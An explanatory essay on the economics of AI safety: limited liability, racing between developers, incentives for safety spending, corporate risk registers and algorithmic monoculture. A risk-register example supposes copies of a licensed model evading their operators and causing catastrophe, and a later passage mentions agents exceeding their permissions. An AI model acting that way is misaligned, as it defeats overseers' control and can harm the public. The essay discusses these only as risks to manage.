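Firms rarely reveal how much care they would take if they had more to lose, but a 2001 Texas law created something close to an experiment. It required oil and gas drillers to hold bonds or insurance for damage that they might otherwise avoid paying for through bankruptcy. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to examine what changed. Four in five drillers had annual revenue below about $1 million. If the judgment-proof model is right, the law should have changed the behaviour of small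 drillers far more than that of large ones.

They did. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations of water protection rules by small drillers fell noticeably after the law passed, while those by large drillers showed no meaningful shift. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the sizes of the effects:

| Outcome | Change, all firms | Change, smallest 80% of firms |
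|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | −25% | −33% |

An orphan well is one that its operator abandons without sealing. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

Some of this improvement came from better practice, and some came from bad operators leaving the industry. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left in the year the requirement took effect, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. The firms with the worst environmental records were among those that left, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production. This illustrates the second half of Shavell's argument, because firms that could not have paid for their accidents had been running wells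 they would not have run if they had borne the full cost.

Some other event in the oil industry might have caused the same changes, so Boomhower compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, where outcomes did not jump at the time of the Texas reform. The estimated effects on firms leaving the industry and on orphan wells stayed close to the originals. The estimated reduction in blowouts fell from 69% to 51%, which is still large.

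Hazardous assets may also end up with the firms that have the least to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells were especially likely to be transferred to low-value firms. The transferred wells kept producing similar amounts but were less likely to be plugged.

The Texas study is good evidence that limited assets lead real companies to take less care, but it is weaker evidence of how a large AI developer would react to the prospect of a catastrophe. One difficulty with compulsory insurance as a remedy is that insurers have no good records of AI catastrophes to learn from, whereas wells leak often enough for them to learn which drillers are dangerous and charge them accordingly. The large drillers were calm, but they could presumably pay for the damage their wells might do. A large AI developer could not pay for the damage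 from a catastrophe, so its position is more like that of a small driller.

### What a rival adds

The firm in Shavell's model has no competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a developer's incentive to race into three parts: discounting, because profits next year are worth more than profits in ten years; the externality, because others bear most of the hazard; and the contest with other developers. Only the contest requires a rival, so a monopoly would still hurry and underspend on safety because of the other two.

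The table shows invented profits, in billions of dollars, for two competing developers that are about to release similar models. Each can finish its safety tests or skip some and release early.

| | Firm B finishes its tests | Firm B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A finishes its tests** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| **Firm A releases early** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

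A earns 2 more by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release early and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had finished their tests. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. It differs from an ordinary externality because the companies also lose, and both would gain from a rule that bound them both. The table does not include the public's losses.

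Competitors often trap one another in this way to everyone else's benefit. In a price war, each firm would prefer that all of them kept prices high, but customers benefit from the lower prices. Such competition becomes harmful when firms save money or time at the expense of people outside the market.

Small changes to the payoffs can change the outcome. A penalty of 3 for early release would make testing the better choice whatever the other firm did. Suppose instead that customers punish only a firm that undercuts a careful rival, so that its profit falls from 8 to 5. Each firm then prefers to test if the other tests and to release early if the other releases early. With these figures, A will test only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to test. A's trust in B therefore affects its decision, whereas in the original table A would release early even if it were certain that B would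 test.

Askell and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why drug companies do not all race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain by being early. Regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs so costly to sell that most people accept even the lowest level of safety that competition would lead to. When they wrote in 2019, AI companies had little regulation of this kind.

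They also name conditions under which the race would be mild. The first company into a market often does worse than those that follow, which can copy its research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies have less to gain from moving fast. Companies that compete repeatedly can also punish a rival that breaks an understanding, which makes restraint easier to sustain than if they competed only once.

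### Racing to a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher case, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins outright. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

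A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that don't know how capable anyone is, themselves included. A team that gives up a little safety becomes slightly more likely to win, and this gain is worth more when enmity is high. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is only one case in n. Balancing the two gives

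s = μ/(en),

or full safety if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety and the danger disappears.

Knowing a rival's capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For the two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while one who sees a wide gap can be careful without losing the lead. Openness between developers helps to build trust in the two-firm table, but it can also intensify a race.

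The percentages follow from the chosen values of μ, e and n and are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what the danger depends on. Its results depend heavily on the assumptions that the race has a finish line, that less safety always means more speed, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI companies may instead be in an endless race in which each tries to stay ahead. The companies would still have an incentive to hurry, especially when the leaders are close together.

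Cutting corners on safety may also seem to have no downside at the time. In a game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company moves forward 1.5 steps in a round if it develops unsafely and 1 step, at a cost, if it develops safely. The unsafe choice is better in every round, but it carries a growing risk of a setback that only the winner faces, after the race ends.

Direct evidence on real developers is more limited than the theory, and nobody has measured how much competition has reduced their safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long run.

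### Rivalry that raises safety spending

Competition can also have the opposite effect. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider supplying a language model to several competing firms, using the example of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If an agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider suffers no direct loss. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies do further training of their own and compete for customers.

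An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. The agency counts this business as a gain, but for the industry as a whole it is a transfer between agencies. A cartel of agencies trying to maximise their joint profit would therefore spend less on safety than competing agencies do.

Suppose five agencies sell services that are about halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the amount of safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency then aims for about 1.5 times the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profit.

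That is a low bar, however. Tsoy also calculates the level that would be best for the industry and its customers together, counting the benefits of cheaper and more plentiful services but not the direct harm that accidents do to customers. In the same example, the agencies fall about 3% short of that level. More rivals do not always help. When the agencies do their own safety training, each of five agencies aims for about 17% less safety data than each of two would, because a firm with a smaller market share gains less from lower costs.

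The provider's safety training improves every agency's chatbot at once, but the provider must bargain for its reward and gets only part of the gain. Suppose it can claim half the gain through subscription fees, and 10,000 of its general examples help an agency only as much as 100 of the agency's own. It then uses a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would jointly gain by paying it to use more, but separate negotiations over fees do not produce that payment.

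Making the provider liable doesn't necessarily solve this. If a regulator only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the model predicts higher fees and no change in safety. Additional liability raises spending on prevention if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which limits the increase.

### Why the missing catastrophe matters

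Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors but not catastrophic risk. This matters because its encouraging result depends on features that catastrophes lack.

In the model, an agency's costs rise with the number of accidents, so preventing one saves it money. The agency also gains business when it becomes safer because its costs fall below its rivals'. Shavell's firm, by contrast, saves nothing by preventing the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. If someone uses an AI model to attack a power grid, the victims may have no dealings with the company that supplied the model. A travel agency that had paid for protection against such misuse would have higher costs than its competitors.

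The division of labour changes too. If a chatbot's provider does too little safety training, the travel agencies using it make up the difference at greater expense, provided they find it worthwhile to train the system themselves. But they cannot make up for a frontier developer's failure to test whether its model can help design a weapon, because they lack the access and expertise, and most people who might misuse the model would not be using a travel agency's chatbot.

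Tsoy also assumes that no agency can drive the others out of the market by adopting AI. The race argument assumes the opposite, that coming first brings a large and lasting advantage, so the two results are compatible. Rivalry can make a deployer more careful about errors its customers notice while making a developer less careful about a disaster it could never pay for. The effect on deployers would fit the survey finding that companies are increasingly attentive to inaccuracy, although the survey did not test the cause.

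### If the owners would die too

An existential catastrophe would kill a company's owners, managers and their families along with everyone else, so it seems to be the one harm that a company cannot leave others to bear. If so, even a selfish developer should be extremely careful about the risks that worry people most. Askell and colleagues point out that a harm that also hits the company or its customers is not wholly an externality, though the company may still give it too little weight.

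The objection has some force. Suppose a million people own the developer and value each of their lives at $10 million. Their lives add $10 trillion to what they stand to lose, far more than the company's assets. If they run the company in their joint interest, then under the earlier formula they spend $92 million on care, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to one in a million. That is four times as much as the company with $10 billion spent when only its money was at stake.

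Society would still want far more spending. At the same value per life, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss 8,000 times as large as the deaths of the owners. The best amount for society to spend is about $182 million, which lowers the chance of those deaths to about one in 8 billion. A risk of one in a million may seem small enough to the owners, but across 8 billion people it amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the owners' share of the loss even smaller.

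The owners may also doubt that holding back would protect them. Suppose two developers would each add a separate 1% chance of catastrophe by releasing a model early. If one holds back, the total risk falls by about one percentage point whatever the other does, so its owners are somewhat safer. Now suppose the danger comes from the technology itself, so that the first early release by anyone creates a 1% chance of catastrophe and a second adds nothing. If the other firm is sure to release early, holding back doesn't reduce the risk and only affects which firm gets the profit.

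*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which firms share the risk of a catastrophe. Under certain conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect their choice. Outside this region, firms that fully account for their own ruin still deploy too early, because with two firms the total loss is twice what each one counts.

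*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, shows how self-interest can lead firms to limit a shared risk. Two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the firms are level with each other, both pause until safety research catches up if they are only slightly past the safe point, but both race if they are far past it. In this model, the risk rises more slowly the further they go, so firms already far past the safe point have less to gain by stopping. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the results show that a high risk rules out perpetual racing, a low risk can sustain it, and firms find it harder to keep pacing themselves when they can hide their capabilities.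 A developer that pauses may therefore be acting purely out of self-interest or out of concern for the public.

Armstrong and colleagues meant their model as a warning, but it supports the same conclusion. In the model, a disaster is equally bad for every team. If two teams with μ = 1 know nothing about anyone's capabilities, they take risks only if their enmity, e, exceeds 0.5, meaning that each considers losing the race more than half as bad as a disaster. That is a strange preference for owners who believe the disaster would kill them. With 20 teams, though, an enmity above 0.05 is enough. If teams can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close enough rival takes some risk at any enmity above zero.

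Whether fear for their own lives restrains developers therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they believe AI is. A developer that puts the chance of extinction near zero sees no reason to fear moving fast, and its more worried competitors know this. Askell and colleagues note that a less cautious company sees little downside to going ahead while others hold back, which makes cautious companies less confident that anyone would match their restraint.

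## What inside a company keeps attention on near and measurable risks?

The people who control a company's budget often learn of a risk from an entry in the risk register, which somebody has to write first. If nobody does, the risk can be dropped before anyone senior has considered it. Economic models usually leave out this step because they treat a company as a single decision-maker that compares the cost of precautions with the loss it expects.

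*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical risk register template from the US standards agency NIST. It is for cybersecurity, but registers for other risks look much the same. For each scenario, staff enter its likelihood and impact, an exposure rating that combines the two, a response with its cost, and an owner. Impact means the effect on the enterprise and its objectives. Staff should bear in mind the expectations of outsiders, such as customers and regulators, as context, but they do not record them directly in the register.

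### Two risks on the same form

Suppose the bank with the bought-in chatbot has $20 billion in assets and $2 billion in capital, and its risk staff look five years ahead. They consider two risks. The first is that the chatbot leaks customer data. The second is a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In this scenario, copies of the model the bank licenses, running at thousands of other firms, evade their operators and cause a catastrophe that ruins the bank. The figures are invented, except for the likelihood of the catastrophe.

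| Field | Customer data leak | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood over five years | 15%, based on leaks at similar banks | Estimates from 0.01% to over 5% |
| Impact on the bank | $4 million | $2 billion, all its capital |
| Exposure | $600,000 | $200,000 to over $100 million |
| Response | Filter out account details | Stop using the model |
| Cost of response | $150,000 | $3 million in lost savings |
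| Exposure after response | $200,000 | Unchanged |
| Owner | Head of information security | Nobody with power over the model |

The high estimate comes from the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which all 24 risks had an estimated chance of more than 5% of causing a catastrophe, even with practical safeguards. The low estimate comes from the forecasting tournaments, which defined catastrophe more strictly. Loss of control ranks below the data leak under the low estimate but is by far the larger risk under the high one.

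The entry would fail even if the bank used the high estimate for the missing number. The filter costs $150,000 and removes $400,000 of expected loss, so it is worth buying. Giving up the chatbot costs $3 million and removes no expected loss, because the model would still be running everywhere else. A sensible risk manager would mark the risk as accepted or leave it out.

The bank can manage a smaller version of loss of control. If it lets an AI agent make payments, the agent might make some that nobody approved. The bank can cap the amounts, require a person to confirm large ones, and make the head of payments responsible for the risk. Loss of control then stays in the risk register as "unauthorised payments", which is useful but covers only the bank's own operations.

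A frontier developer can fill in more of the form because it controls the model. It would still struggle to say how much a given response lowers the risk, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice. It may also be unclear who owns each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on risk governance, which includes naming risk owners, setting up risk committees and auditing. The median score was 20%, and none of the 12 had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management. The scores are based on the developers' safety frameworks, so some developers may have arrangements that their frameworks don't mention.

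### No past cases to count

Risk staff normally estimate an event's likelihood from its base rate, which is how often it has happened in comparable cases. Banks have had many data leaks, but nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by a loss of control over AI, so any estimate of its likelihood depends on judgement, and experts' judgements vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey in which roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress.

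Uncertainty also affects less extreme risks. In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. According to the Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, 62% thought they were not. The organisers chose the panel, so the percentage is weak evidence about companies in general, but the panellists' reasons are informative. Several said that the technology was changing faster than companies could adapt. The MIT professor Sanjay Sarma thought that the range of risks was causing "analysis paralysis". David Hardoon, head of the data company Aboitiz Data Innovation, argued that most of the risks are not specific to AI. If he is right, existing departments can handle many of them, but nobody may raise a risk that falls outside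 every department's work.

Staff may also favour measurable harms within a single product. Developers of language models can look for quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some users, or representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes of a social group. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), some practitioners reported having less incentive to measure representational harms. A company loses customers when its service is poor, but much of the harm from a stereotype may fall on people who are not its customers.

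It can be harder to prove that preventing a harm saves money than to find the harm. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly staff responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. One former intern's task was to show that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful engagement alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough evidence, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to collecting it. Without that proof, the company kept pursuing engagement.

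### Deadlines and promotions

A short planning period can make a company neglect even its own future losses. Suppose the bank could spend $300,000 this year to make its chatbot able to run on another supplier's model, which would save it an expected $100,000 a year for five years. The bank would gain $200,000 overall, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results would see a $200,000 loss and probably decline.

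Interviews suggest that such incentives are common. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that, however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". Others described product teams that agreed with their advice but had to meet a launch date. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. The intern had three bosses in three months. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, one manager explained that promotions depended on shipping products, so a safety question with no clear answer could slow a manager's career.

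Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, found a similar lack of support when they interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said they had no adequate way to measure the effect of their work. When one interviewee raised unfair algorithms, colleagues asked "Whose job is this?", a question the owner field in a register is supposed to settle.

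Conditions have improved since then, but not everywhere. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Newer studies describe more specialised jobs, and fairness tests that are routine rather than one person's initiative. But more than 120 of the 161 mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups find it especially hard to make room for this work.

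One interview with someone outside responsible AI suggests that people who work in the field are not exaggerating their need for more support, though they might have reason to. A director at a large technology company told Ali's team that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced, even though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

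A more serious limitation is that most of these studies concern fairness, privacy and transparency in older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers, where the pressures may differ. For ordinary companies, though, the findings probably understate how hard it is to draw attention to catastrophic risk. Biased software already harms identifiable people, and many countries have laws against it. Staff who struggle to delay a launch over bias would have a weaker case for delaying it over an event that has never happened.

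### Few specialists and a closed model

Even a willing company may lack people who can assess the risks. Ellen Nielsen, Chevron's chief data officer, told the MIT Sloan Management Review panel that demand for experts in AI governance and risk was growing faster than supply. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lacked the expertise for it. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which were appropriate.

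When specialists are scarce, managers have reason to assign them to risks that already carry a legal duty. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy ranked first in all of them, which is consistent with the strong influence of privacy law.

A company that buys its AI also has to assess a system it cannot inspect. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to firms in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 100 firms completed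 the survey. They described their own practices, so the true level of understanding may be lower.

In the 2024 survey, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the UK Parliament that managers' understanding of models was a concern, perhaps especially where third parties supply the models.

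The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) doesn't cover generative AI. Even if it did, it would offer little help to a US bank of the size in the example, because it is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The supplier cannot see everything its customers do with the model. Deng and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm in such a chain cannot see who did what. A fault that arises between two firms can therefore be missing from both risk registers, even if each firm fills in its own honestly.

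### What directors owe and what investors need to know

Directors decide how much risk a company should take, and they owe their legal duties to the company rather than to everyone it might harm. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, while considering matters such as the community and the environment.

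Directors' legal duties to the company allow them to spend shareholders' money on protecting outsiders, though some managers believe otherwise. Courts seldom overrule an honest and informed business decision, and directors can usually defend spending on safety as a way to protect the company's reputation or long-term value. But the duties give a board little reason to consider harm to outsiders. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors neglect its interests, while outsiders harmed by its AI cannot enforce those duties.

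Materiality narrows attention in a similar way. Under US Supreme Court decisions, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To judge whether an uncertain event is material, a company considers both how probable it is and how large it would likely be relative to the company's activities as a whole.

Suppose a bank makes $200 million in profit a year, and a fault in its chatbot would cost the public $50 million, of which the bank would have to pay $2 million. The bank's share is 1% of its annual profit, and auditors often use 5% as a starting point for judging whether a loss is material. The full $50 million would be a quarter of the bank's profit, but its investors would not bear most of that. The bank could reasonably treat the fault as immaterial unless it threatened the bank's reputation or broke the law.

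A catastrophe would matter to any investor, but the risk of one may not help them much in judging a particular company. If a catastrophe would ruin every bank equally, that risk gives investors no reason to prefer one bank's shares to another's. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules use a broader test, called double materiality, under which covered companies also report their significant effects on people and the environment.

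### Managing blame

The accounting scholar Michael Power argues in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that as organisations face more demands to account for failures, their staff become preoccupied with secondary risks, meaning risks to their own reputation. They may then focus on showing that they followed a proper process and give less attention to the primary risk, the harm itself.

Preventing harm and avoiding blame can call for different decisions. A bank could buy a certificate for its chatbot, which might do little to prevent errors but would help the bank defend itself if something went wrong. It could instead run its own demanding tests, which might find serious faults but would also leave a written record that the bank knew about them. A manager who fears blame more than harm has reason to prefer the certificate. Shared failures are even safer for such a manager, because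 if every bank used the same model, none would look unusually careless.

Some of the interviews fit this account. Rakova's interviewees said their organisations acted mostly in response to bad press or legal pressure, and some won support by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out. But here the fear of blame helped the people at risk, because it persuaded managers to deal with a harm they might have ignored. Fear of blame motivates companies most when a journalist could find the victims and name the company responsible, so, like liability, it gives them little reason to address harm that is hard to trace.

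A company engages in symbolic compliance when it responds to outside pressure with procedures that leave its practices unchanged. The sociologist Lauren Edelman documented how American employers did this in response to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they set up offices and complaint procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good faith even where employers treated workers the same as before. Deng and colleagues report that the legal scholar Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy, and they think it may be emerging in responsible AI.

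Ali and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the bank adopts a policy of testing its chatbot for bias but never runs the tests. In the other, it runs them every quarter, but the tests have little to do with how the chatbot treats customers. The second would be harder for outsiders to detect, because the company does what its policy requires. Even a good test may not lead to any changes. Ali's team cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not carried out.

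All of this can happen without bad faith. Most of the ethics workers Ali's team interviewed found their colleagues agreeable and willing to help. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites several studies on the danger of "check-the-box" exercises, and links this danger to fast-paced, profit-driven work. A team with two days to complete an assessment will probably fill in the form whether or not it has time to investigate, and outsiders can't easily tell a hasty assessment from a thorough one.

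### When paperwork builds capacity

Formal procedures can also give people inside a company the means to change it. The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, as summarised by Rakova and colleagues, found that broad and unclear privacy requirements led companies to rely on the judgement of in-house privacy professionals, who gained independence and power as a result. Bamberger and Mulligan suggest putting privacy on the board's agenda and building expertise into each business unit.

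Edelman and Bamberger and Mulligan both start from a vague legal demand but reach opposite results. The difference may lie in who interprets the demand. A privacy officer who can reach the board and delay a product has some chance of changing it, while an office that only handles paperwork does not. Bamberger and Mulligan consider both this internal pressure and outside scrutiny necessary.

There are also signs that companies are building real capacity to manage AI risks. Many studies in Deng's review found that companies created jobs and set aside money because they expected regulation, before anyone enforced it. Some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation, which gives them a personal reason to do it well. However, studies of regulated fields such as finance and health care found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the skills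 to do it. Building capacity can also be slow. Yasodara Cordova, a researcher on the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, said that companies needed nearly a decade of regulation before they began to manage privacy risks better.

Some companies have started to keep internal databases of failures that users report. After a few years, the bank could use such records to estimate how often answers are wrong, instead of guessing, and to check whether its filters work. The records would help much less with an unprecedented catastrophe, although a record of smaller incidents, such as agents exceeding their permissions, could show whether warning signs were becoming more common.

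## Is it enough if every firm manages its own AI risks well?

A company that leaves catastrophic risks out of its risk register may still be doing its job. The bank with the bought-in chatbot can limit what the chatbot does, check its answers and refund customers it misleads, but the bank cannot retrain the model or stop strangers from misusing it. On one view, this narrow scope is a reasonable division of labour, because if every organisation managed the risks it controls, developers would make their models safe, banks would use them sensibly, and governments would deal with whatever remained.

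### The case for a narrow scope

Suppose 10,000 companies license the same model, and each spends $200,000 a year testing whether it could help someone build a weapon. Together they would spend $2 billion a year repeating one another's work, and do it badly because they cannot inspect the model's training. The developer could run better tests once, for far less. The experts in Saeri's survey likewise held developers and governments mainly responsible.

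British finance already divides some of the work in this way. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes a "Shared Responsibility Model" in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). A taskforce of firms and authorities published the model, which is an agreed baseline for managing security risks between AI suppliers and the financial firms that use their services.

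Firms that protect their own money can also protect everyone else without meaning to. In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), one main reason was that firms found these systems too hard to interpret and predict, and judged that the risks of using them this way outweighed the gains.

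A risk team's attention is also limited. If it has time for ten investigations a year and devotes one to a hypothetical superintelligence, it has nine left for problems that hurt customers now, such as fraud and biased lending. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This complaint is convincing for dangers that a company cannot influence, but much weaker for the failure of a shared supplier, which a bank can prepare for in ways that also help its own customers.

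The division of labour also leaves a gap. Neither the developer nor the bank decides how many companies will depend on one model, since that number results from thousands of separate purchases. Training the model better does not lower the number, and the developer earns more as it grows.

### Twenty firms and one model

Suppose 20 firms each face a 1% chance a year that their AI system fails badly. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k firms fail in the same year is

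C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms out of 20. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 20 gives a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁵ that ten or more fail together. If all 20 use one model that fails as a whole, the chance is 1%.

If a failure costs a firm $10 million, its expected loss is $100,000 a year in both cases, so they would look the same in its risk register. The table adds two arrangements in between, and each firm's own chance of failure is 1% in every row.

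| How the firms get their models | At least one firm fails | Ten or more fail | All 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate models | 18% | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| Four models, five firms on each | 3.9% | 0.06% | 1 in 100 million |
| Two models, ten firms on each | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| One model | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A shared model makes most years look safer. When 20 firms use separate models, at least one fails in about 18 years out of 100, compared with one year in 100 when they all share a model, but in that year all 20 fail together. Adding a second supplier and splitting the firms evenly makes a year with at least ten failures twice as likely, because either model can bring down ten firms. This lowers the expected harm only if 20 failures at once are more than twice as bad as ten.

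Real firms' risks are partly shared, and even a small amount of sharing matters. If only a tenth of each firm's 1% risk came from a shared component, the chance of ten or more firms failing together would still be about 0.1%.

Sound purchasing can create the problem. Suppose the 20 firms start with separate models, and a supplier then offers a more reliable one that fails only 0.5% of the time. Each firm that switches saves an expected $50,000 a year, so all 20 together save $1 million a year. Suppose also that when ten or more firms have failures at once, customers have nowhere else to go and the public loses a further $5 billion. Once all 20 have switched, the expected public loss rises from almost nothing to $25 million a year. Every firm chose the more reliable model, but none could remove this risk alone, because if one went back to its old model, the other 19 would still fail together.

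### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms with common parts. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In its model, two employers hire one after the other from the same pool of applicants. Each ranks the applicants using either its own reviewer or a common algorithm that is more accurate than either reviewer.

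The same logic applies in this example with invented figures. One of three applicants is outstanding, the other two are equally ordinary, and the employer that picks first is chosen at random. Each pair of applicants in the wrong order makes a reviewer's ranking half as likely and the algorithm's ranking 0.45 times as likely. A reviewer then puts the outstanding applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 61% of the time. The table shows each employer's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

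| | B uses its reviewer | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its reviewer** | A 44.2%, B 44.2% | A 43.0%, B 46.5% |
| **A uses the algorithm** | A 46.5%, B 43.0% | A 43.9%, B 43.9% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both use it, both end up slightly worse off than if they had kept their reviewers. If the first employer overlooks an outstanding applicant, a second employer using the same algorithm is more likely to repeat the mistake than one with its own reviewer.

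The loss in this example is small, and such losses may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that there is a limit to how much firms' selfish choices can reduce overall welfare in a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. The paper leaves open whether the same holds in other models, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's.

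Overall welfare can stay high even when every decision-maker fails the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance. If five employers independently reject one in ten qualified applicants, only one qualified applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If they all use the same model in the same way, one in ten is. Each employer would see the same rejection rate in both cases.

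Bommasani's team tested this on standard datasets and found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. Two banks that license the same model may therefore share fewer of its faults than the 20-firm example assumes. That example fits an outage better than a biased answer, because an outage stops every customer's system at once, while one bank's adjustments might remove a bias that another's do not.

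### What financial authorities have found

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, examined how financial firms rely on a few AI suppliers. It pointed to three weaknesses: how much depends on a supplier (criticality), how few suppliers there are (concentration), and how hard it would be to replace one (substitutability). According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB also found that dependence on suppliers and correlations between markets were particularly hard to monitor, partly because authorities had little data.

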